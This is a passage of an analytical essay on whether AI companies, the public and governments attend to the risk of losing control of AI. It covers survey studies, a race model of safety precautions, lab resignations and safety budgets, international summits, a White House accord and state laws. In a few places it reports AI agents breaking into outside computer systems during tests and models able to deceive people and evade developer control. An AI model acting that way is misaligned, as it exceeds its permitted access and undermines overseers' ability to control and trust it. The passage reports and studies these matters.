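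The exception, the belief that automated technology means well, is the most relevant to loss of control. People who believe this have good reason to worry less if they are right. They would be wrong about a misaligned AI, and users can learn very little from an advanced AI's friendly manner about whether it is misaligned.

The Chinese respondents who saw more risk in AI were slightly more willing to accept it in their lives. *Beyond Risk Reduction* suggests this may be because people who trust the government to supervise a technology can recognise its dangers and still rely on it. If so, people can pay attention to a risk, in the sense of believing in it, without changing what they do. Confidence in safety testing could have a similar effect.

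### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics of AI companies have the reverse worry. They say talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography, and that this suits the companies. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits. A control group saw none.

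The headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people still rated as more likely than catastrophic ones. The second experiment gave some evidence of distraction, as participants who had read about existential risk thought present harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for running many tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

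*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites this result to argue that when someone claims one concern about AI distracts from another, readers should usually assume the claim is false. This rule has some support when both concerns are worries. In the first experiment, reading about extinction even made people think AI was more capable of causing present harms.

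But the rule does not extend to benefits. Worries about extinction and bias both make AI seem worse, so under the affect heuristic we would expect them to rise together. Good news makes AI seem better, which should reduce both worries. It is therefore quite possible that fear of extinction leaves concern about bias intact while excitement about AI's medical uses weakens both.

In a study by Hoes and Gilardi, one group read only about AI's benefits and then rated existential risks. Their article graphs this group's ratings but discusses only the effects of the existential-risk headlines. The data are public, so another researcher could check whether reading about benefits changed how people rated the risks.

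Any questionnaire is also limited in what it can show about distraction, because participants can give both kinds of harm a high rating without having to choose between them. But a regulator with ten staff cannot assign all ten to both, and a newspaper has limited space on its front page. Even when people are concerned about both harms, they could lack the time and money to attend to each.

### Catastrophic risk and the people who decide

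Few of these studies asked specifically about loss of control. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) included separate questions on humans losing control to AI and on how well safety testing works, but it examined the effect of describing AI in human terms, not the effect of describing AI's benefits.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University raised its median estimate of existential risk from AI, supposing that advanced AI develops unimpeded, from 50% to 70% after a talk and a two-sided conversation on the subject. People who already knew the subject well changed their minds less. The audience was hardly typical, since its median started at 50%, while Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey with a somewhat different question in which the median machine-learning researcher gave 5%. Still, a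 rise of 20 percentage points suggests that many people's estimates change easily. A talk about AI's benefits, such as cures and economic growth, might lower them just as much, and it would be useful to test this on a similar audience.

The larger gap is that most participants were students, paid survey volunteers and members of the public, who do not decide when a company releases a model. Brauner and colleagues' 119 academics come closest, but writing papers about AI is different from running a company that sells it. The affect heuristic could be weaker among executives, who know a great deal about their systems and can ask for detailed evidence. The experts' weaker correlation between risk and benefit gives this some support. However, Finucane and colleagues found signs that people rely more on their feelings when they are short of time, and executives work to launch dates. Executives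 also have commercial reasons to think well of their products.

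## Does competition draw AI companies away from the control problem?

Executives who understand the risk of losing control of AI may still do too little about it, because caution could slow their company down and let a less careful rival build the dangerous system first. Their caution would then seem to have achieved nothing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem.

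### A race in which everyone knows the danger

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of precaution, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The chance of disaster is then 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's level of precaution, regardless of how careful the other teams were.

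Suppose Team A has a capability of 0.5 and a precaution level of 0.9, which gives it a score of −0.4. Team B has a capability of 0.3. If B is as careful as A, it scores −0.6 and loses, and the chance of disaster is 10%. If B cuts its precautions to 0.6, it scores −0.3 and wins, and the chance of disaster rises to 40%.

B knows all this when it decides. Its choice depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, *e*, which measures how much a team minds a rival's success. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. If B lets A win, it can expect 0.9 × (1 − *e*). If B cuts its precautions and wins, it can expect 0.6. B therefore does better by cutting them whenever *e* is above one third, which means it thinks A's success is less than two thirds as good as its own. So B can have reason to quadruple the risk even if it doesn't hate A.

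A could then lower its own precautions to just under 0.8 and retake the lead, and B could cut again. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the cutting stops when B would no longer gain from undercutting A, which happens when A's precaution level equals its lead in capability (here 0.2) divided by enmity. A, the more capable team, still wins, but with far less caution than it started with. With an enmity of 0.5, A's precaution level ends up at 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. With an enmity of 1, the chance is 80%.

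Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for the average risk when nobody can predict how capable the teams will be. The table shows the results for teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

| | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
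| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In these cases, more rivals and more hostility both raise the risk. More surprisingly, so does more knowledge, because a team that finds out it is behind, or only just ahead, has a reason to take chances it would otherwise have avoided. AI companies can compare their released models on public benchmarks, so their situation is probably closer to the right-hand column than to the left.

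The model leaves out a great deal. It has only one winner, and carelessness harms a team only if it ends in disaster, whereas a real company whose agent deletes customers' files will lose customers. But every team in the model knows the exact probability of disaster, takes it into account, and cuts its precautions anyway. Competition can therefore change people's decisions without changing their beliefs about the risk, so executives who are worried about it may still be racing.

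### Resignations and shorter tests

The best-known complaint that this was happening dates from 2024. OpenAI had set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people and, according to Lawfare, had publicly pledged 20% of its computing resources to the team. Jan Leike, who led the team with chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also said the team had been "struggling for compute", meaning computing power. Sutskever left too, and OpenAI dissolved the team almost at once. Fortune (2024) listed further departures, including that of John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders.

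Lawfare concluded that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. In the race model, a company can take the risk seriously and still give its computing power to the next product, so OpenAI's conduct may have a less damning explanation, though not a more reassuring one.

Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relayed a Financial Times story that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for newer models, which one current tester called reckless. When the publication Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The accounts came from a few unnamed people. Better tools might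 explain some of the time saved, but they seem less likely to explain a fall from six months to a week.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In posts that day, Coxon accused both companies of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

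Stanciuc (2026) sets out Coxon's argument in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. In Coxon's account, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. This argument matches the race model, except for Coxon's view that private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

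Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that no such plan was clearly on track. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him".

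Coxon's account is one person's, and Axios pointed out that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. Sceptics also suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem powerful. That might explain warnings that a product is dangerously capable, but it is hard to see what a company gains when its head of alignment science admits there is no plan.

As of late November, competition had not stopped staff at Anthropic and OpenAI from believing in the risk. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their employers could safely release their most capable internal models. Some were debating whether to train new ones at all.

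### How much goes to safety?

The resources a company devotes to safety are easier to measure than its sincerity, but few companies publish the figures. Anthropic did so in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July. AI-driven research and development took about 12%.

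The 6% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, covers one week at that company alone, and predates the changes it announced in the autumn. It looks small for a company that presents itself as more careful than its competitors, and it is well below the 20% OpenAI once promised, although the two percentages may not measure the same thing. Anthropic also says it would expect its numbers to change if companies coordinated to slow down, which implies that the lack of coordination affects them now.

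A small share can still be a lot of money. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That total includes the cost of serving customers, so at July's share, safety research received less than $600 million. If total spending quadruples in a year and the company divides it in the same way, the safety budget quadruples too. Even if safety's share halved, its budget would double. Whether that would count as neglect depends on how quickly the control problem grows. If a more capable model takes proportionately more work to understand and control, the share is the better measure.

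There are only rough estimates of how many people work on AI safety. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026), Olson estimated that they might all fit on a single transatlantic flight, and described investment in their jobs as a "rounding error" next to the money spent on making AI systems more powerful. If that was even roughly right, Anthropic's later transfer of more than 100 employees to safety projects was a big change. Rojas reports that they came from pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and inference (running the finished models).

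*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computers between capability research, safety research and customers. In this analysis, moving computers from capability research to safety research delays dangerous models and gives safety research more time, but customers wait longer for better products. Moving computers from customers to safety research does not change when new capabilities arrive.

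Gan finds that shifting substantial resources from serving customers to safety early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a more optimistic starting assumption. Cutting capability research as well lowers the probability by less than one further percentage point, even in the best case tested. These results depend on an assumed relationship between safety research and risk, which nobody has measured, and a 51% chance of catastrophe is still very high. But if the assumption is roughly right, a company could make itself considerably safer without falling behind in capability. It would have to serve its customers less, which a company competing for revenue may find just as hard as slowing its capability research.

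### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also make companies more careful. In a "race to the top", a careful company that succeeds commercially pushes its rivals to be careful too. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this is supposed to work. Rivals can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices also attract good researchers, and companies that want to hire those researchers have to match the practices. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

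In the race model, this means precautions would slow a team down less. If better recruits and more loyal customers made up for half of what a team loses by being careful, the effect would be the same as doubling the range of the teams' capabilities. With two fully hostile teams that each know only their own capability, doubling that range from 1 to 2 cuts the average risk from 67% to 33%. So a race to the top could help a great deal, but it would not make the race safe by itself.

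Amodei admits "a real tension" in the strategy. It works best for the leading company, which can pull others up more strongly, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to the top, and encourages everyone else to run both. This is a poor trade if, as Mowshowitz thinks, the "top" is still woefully inadequate. Amodei also concedes that the strategy works to some extent from second place, which weakens the case for leading. Mowshowitz also doubts the recruitment story, since candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever they think they are expected to praise.

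There is some evidence that companies do improve. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI came first for risk assessment because it used a broader set of tests and worked more with outside testers, and Meta rose from sixth place overall to fourth. But a race to the top has not raised standards at every company. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and it, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France all received failing grades. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all gradually dropped earlier bans on military uses. Military use is a separate issue from loss of control, but these changes show that the leading companies can loosen their standards together as well as tighten them.

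OpenAI's behaviour in August 2026 further complicates the answer. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also introduced monitoring that added about 20% to the compute used by the work it covered, and said it would not pass the cost on to customers. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down.

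OpenAI, which critics had accused of rushing, therefore slowed down before Anthropic, its supposedly more careful rival. It seems to have been responding to two events rather than to Anthropic's example. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a code-hosting firm, during a test. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in its own framework. Fear of a specific danger can evidently outweigh the pressure to race for at least a couple of weeks.

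### Asking for everyone to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement about competitive pressure, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026) counted signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the number later rose to 1,171. The signatories write that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They add that every company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They ask the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace that acceleration.

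The signatories also included senior staff, among them Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Leike, now at Anthropic, and Schulman, now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed too.

The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the criticisms that followed the request. Some critics saw it as virtue signalling, naivety about China, or an attempt by established companies to write rules that suit themselves. Others asked why the industry needed Washington to stop work it could stop on its own.

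The race model shows why people who ask for a limit on everyone while refusing to slow down alone may be quite consistent. Suppose Teams A and B again have an enmity of 0.5. If they race, A wins with a precaution level of 0.4, and the outcome is worth 0.4 to A and 0.2 to B. If an enforceable rule holds both at 0.9, A still wins, but the outcome is worth 0.9 to A and 0.45 to B, so even the loser is better off. A cannot get this result by keeping its own precautions at 0.9 without the rule, because B would take fewer precautions and win.

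That supports the signatories' reasoning more than it demonstrates their commitment. They asked for the tools to slow AI development but did not call for a slowdown, and signing required little of them.

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that followed Coxon's resignation. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because it increasingly helps to build its own successors, and that the Hugging Face incident had also persuaded him to call for a slower pace. He proposed three steps:

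1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

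Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later encouraged similar steps across the industry. Evaluators could make the other two steps easier, because a company has less reason to undercut its rivals if it can trust that they are keeping their promises.

Amodei did not support a slowdown in 2023, when others first called for one. He explains that the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Trying to do so would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models can deceive people and act on their own, so researchers can learn much more from them, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This argument about research is reasonable, but it implies that the best time to slow down is when models are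 already becoming dangerous, which is also when they are most valuable to the companies that would have to wait.

### Six weeks or three days?

Amodei calls Anthropic's pretraining delay of at least six weeks "very substantial", but the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates with its model that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), a member of the group, reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and thinks it is slightly too low.

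Amodei compares the delay with Anthropic's lead over its rivals, while Lifland estimates when dangerous capabilities will arrive. If a company is three months ahead, six weeks is half its lead. But Anthropic's other research continues while the pretraining run waits, so most of the time is not lost. Both can be right, because the delay can take away much of Anthropic's lead while barely changing when dangerous capabilities arrive.

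The cost is good evidence that Anthropic was paying attention. It is weaker evidence about safety, which depends on what the company does with the six weeks. Lifland's estimate of two or three days counts only the delay in dangerous capabilities. The benefit could be larger if the company uses the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, as Amodei says it will.

Lifland is more enthusiastic about a smaller-sounding promise. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lifland's group estimates that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require,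 the group estimates delays of about two months for the first and three and a half to five months for the second. A waiting period has more effect because it slows the loop in which each model helps to build the next.

In the discussion under StanislavKrym's post, some readers doubted that the six-week delay was real. One asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time refining those models anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Outsiders cannot check this, but evaluators with the same access as employees could. The timing also invites suspicion, because Amodei announced the delay 11 days after the company's stock market debut on 19 November, when it had already raised $81 billion in the largest initial offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).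 However, Anthropic also had new shareholders to please by then, and Lotz reports that it will postpone the training further if necessary.

### Why Amodei rejects a pause

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

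Mowshowitz's complaint that Amodei opens these essays with AI's promise is relevant to the second reason. The September essay starts with the death of Amodei's father from a disease that became curable a few years later, and with Amodei's own early-stage cancer. The November essay starts with his first career as a biologist. Both turn to the risks within two paragraphs and then argue for slowing down, so the openings are weak evidence that hope has made him less attentive to the risks. The benefits come up again later as a reason not to pause. They do affect that decision, but they cannot settle it without an estimate of the risk.

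Anthropic's strategy depends heavily on the belief that safe development is possible. Amodei writes that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz objects that Amodei has to take this position, because nothing else would justify the strategy. Hubinger's admission that the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence is in tension with Amodei's claim but doesn't contradict it, since the problem may be solvable even though no one has solved it yet. But a promise to stop if the belief changes is useful only if the company is willing to notice evidence against it, and having rivals close behind gives the company strong reasons not to.

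A commenter under StanislavKrym's post uses illustrative numbers to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop unilaterally. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance when someone else does, then stopping lowers the chance of a good outcome. The arithmetic is correct, but the commenter treats the rivals' speed and care as fixed. If Anthropic's presence makes everyone hurry, as Amodei partly concedes, the rivals' 60% might have been higher without it. Every company can also make the same argument by assuming that it is the most careful, which is true of at most one of them.

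Lifland shares the concern about China but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland therefore thinks an international agreement is probably necessary, and would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. Lifland would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing the race. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but he would keep building while governments try to arrange it.

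## Have governments turned from loss of control to growth?

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how far AI development should slow, but both need governments to arrange a slowdown. Governments have met at four international AI summits since 2023, each of which ended with a joint statement, and these statements are a useful record of how much governments think about loss-of-control risk.

The Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank in Washington, sees a steep decline in that record. It says governments at the fourth summit treated AI less as a hazard than as "an economic asset to win". As evidence, it notes that their final declaration contains neither "risk" nor "safety".

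### Four summits

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and of potentially catastrophic harm. The word "risk" occurs more than 15 times, but the opening sentence is about AI's "enormous global opportunities", and benefits to health, education, food security and clean energy follow soon after.

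Companies made few detailed promises at this stage. British ministers told Parliament that they had encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies. The government had also launched the first AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests models. Bengio was to lead a review of the science, which became the Safety Report.

Governments were most explicit about loss of control at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, 2024) includes a ministerial statement from 27 countries and the EU, though not China. The ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model's ability or tendency "to evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They agreed to work with companies on thresholds beyond which such risks would be severe.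 They also hoped AI would improve public services and raise productivity in manufacturing, logistics and finance.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from the policy archive AGORA, reproduces the voluntary promises made in Seoul by sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit and set its own threshold for intolerable risk. If it could not keep a model's risks below that threshold, it would "not develop or deploy" the model at all.

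France dropped "safety" from the title of the third summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and called it the AI Action Summit. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Council of the EU, 2025), which EU delegations received in advance, praises the safety work at Bletchley and Seoul but does not mention loss of control. It mostly covers wider access, sustainability, jobs and innovation. When Transformer's *Leaked* (2025) published a draft, the campaigner Andrea Miotti complained that it ignored the dangers of superintelligent AI while company executives were openly rushing to build it. The frameworks companies had promised at Seoul were due by the Paris summit, which produced no new safety promise of that kind. France announced €109 billion of investment in AI.

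The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement. According to CEPA, they feared it would slow innovation and thought it did too little about security. The second reason shows that a government can reject a statement for being too weak. That explanation fits the American refusal less well, because Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

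The fourth summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published on the website of India's embassy in Belgrade, supports CEPA's account. The words "risk", "safety", "control" and "oversight" do not appear in it. Governments promised to spread access to AI, teach people to use it, and apply it to science and economic growth. They came closest to discussing loss of control in a short passage on "Secure and Trusted AI", where they recognised the importance of security and of voluntary measures led by industry.

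CEPA gets two details slightly wrong, though neither affects the finding. It says the declaration described "potential security aspects" as important, but governments wrote that "deepening our understanding" of those aspects was important, which is even weaker. It also counts 91 countries, while the embassy's list has 87, plus the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund.

In Delhi, companies committed to publishing anonymised usage statistics, so that researchers could study AI's effects on jobs and skills, and to testing models better in languages and cultures that developers have neglected (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all took part, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*. Both commitments are worthwhile, but neither is about whether people can control a model.

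### Did attention fall as far as the words?

A summit declaration is a poor measure of what governments believe, because the host chooses the agenda and every signatory can object to a sentence. The signatories in Delhi included the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran, and a text acceptable to all of them was unlikely to include much about a contested danger. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft from 10 February, already contains the final wording of the security passage, so what that passage omits is weak evidence of what delegates discussed when they arrived a week later.

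The summits had also grown much larger. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) put attendance at 100 people at Bletchley, over 1,000 in Paris and 600,000 in Delhi. Delhi was the first summit that people could attend without an invitation. A hundred guests can spend two days on one problem, but an event for 600,000 people will cover many topics, so the share devoted to loss of control would have fallen even if more people had been working on the problem.

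Some of that work moved outside the official programme. Alanoca and Okolo describe how groups concerned with AI ethics and safety, such as AI Safety Connect, began to organise their own meetings alongside it. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed loss of control and other dangers "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome.

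Governments also kept testing models. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both bodies dropped "safety" from their names but expanded their testing work. The newsletter Superintelligence reported that in 2026 the American centre made new agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and that Microsoft signed a similar agreement with the British institute.

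The change in what companies were asked to promise is harder to dismiss. At Seoul, governments asked developers to say when they would stop, but by Delhi they were asking for usage statistics. The Seoul promises did not lapse, but governments asked for other things at the next two summits. Diplomatic attention to loss of control therefore did fall, and the change went beyond vocabulary, though technical work on it continued with less publicity.

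### Why access came first

Abhishek Singh, who led much of the planning for the Delhi summit, told Transformer for its article *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* that the safety of frontier models remained "on the table" but that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park". He accepted that the risks existed but said that over two years "the worst has not come true".

That is reasonable evidence about the models of those two years but much weaker evidence about later ones, because people who worry about loss of control mostly expect it from systems more capable than any yet built. Transformer notes that only a week earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had said they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models.

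A better argument is that an agenda about access gives most governments decisions they can actually take. Only the United States and China can build frontier models. A government with no AI industry cannot order a developer to test a model or hold it back, but it can train its workforce, negotiate for access to computing power and make sure that models work in its languages. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society and Rachel Adams of the Global Centre on AI Governance also told Transformer that the safety field had not done enough to include poorer countries. If they are right, those countries had little reason to treat AI safety as their concern.

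These countries also worry about control, in the sense of depending on foreign suppliers. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, argued in Delhi that every government and hospital that runs on AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button", because a foreign supplier might withdraw the service. A country that relies on such a supplier has lost some control over its own affairs, even if the supplier has perfect control of the model. Building local AI capacity would help with this problem, but not with a model that its own developer could not stop.

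The argument from capacity also has a limit, because a country that cannot build frontier AI would still suffer if someone else lost control of it. Such a country has no say in the decisions of the company taking the risk, so it has a strong reason to want loss of control covered in an international declaration, where its signature counts as much as any other country's. Lucia Velasco of the Oxford Martin School proposes that a small group of leading AI countries and companies deal with the safety of advanced systems, while a larger forum deals with public benefits. This would probably get more done than a summit with seven themes, but it would leave most of humanity out of the discussion about risk.

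### The White House accord

Loss of control partly returned to the official agenda in Washington later in 2026, even though Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, had rejected global governance of AI at the Delhi summit and urged other countries to adopt American technology. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had got into outside computer systems during tests. On 29 September, President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Amodei signed for Anthropic and Elon Musk for xAI.

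The accord asks each company that trains frontier models for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", in the words that Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes.
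2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord goes further than Seoul by making an outside check one of its four layers and requiring someone on the board to hear the results. At Seoul, the companies had promised to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". But the accord is weaker than Seoul in another respect, because none of its layers sets a level of risk at which a company must stop. A company could follow all four, learn that its model was poorly controlled, and still carry on, arguing that it was fixing the fault.

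No law enforces the accord's measures. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

In the Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". Basu drew the first two parts of that summary largely from the day's other events, and the four layers alone would not justify them. That morning Trump launched an AI-powered website for government services and vowed not to "stifle" the technology. Hours later he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Washington also chose self-regulation as its response to what Basu calls the most alarming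 run of AI safety failures so far, whereas a government more worried about those failures might have proposed rules.

The people in the room disagreed about what they had signed. Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, seemed to treat the matter as settled when he announced that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Within a week Trump had also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the treasury secretary as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A group that senior can get a great deal done, but its creation is not evidence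 that it will spend its time on loss of control.

Basu describes the mood fairly but understates the content of the text. The president signed a document about monitoring models' alignment, even though the administration had started dismantling its predecessor's AI policies as soon as it took office. The administration kept its optimism and light-touch approach, but it still had to respond to concerns about alignment.

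### Laws that name the risk

EU lawmakers wrote loss of control into law while the summits were dropping it. The preamble of the AI Act, which became law in 2024, repeats the Bletchley phrase about "unintended issues of control". The code of practice that followed in July 2025, five months after the Paris summit, lists loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and following the code is one way to show that they have done so.

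California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the White House accord. It covers catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. One of the listed causes is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Large developers must publish how they deal with such risks, including the risk that a model gets round oversight while the company uses it internally. They must also report certain incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and can face fines of up to $1 million for each violation.

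The law's reporting duty is narrow. It covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A model that broke into another company's computers during a test and hurt nobody would probably not qualify, so warning signs of a disaster could go unreported.

The Trump administration has tried to limit state laws of this kind. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists among the administration's achievements a December 2025 order intended to protect innovation from the cost of complying with rules that differ from state to state.

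The new Congress may take a different view. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, strong legislation is much more likely than before, although Trump would still have to sign it. The most drastic proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI. In November, Reason reported that Casar's priority for the new Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Trump has just named an era after super intelligence and seems unlikely to sign a ban on it, so hearings and disclosure rules are more likely.

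### What changed governments' minds?

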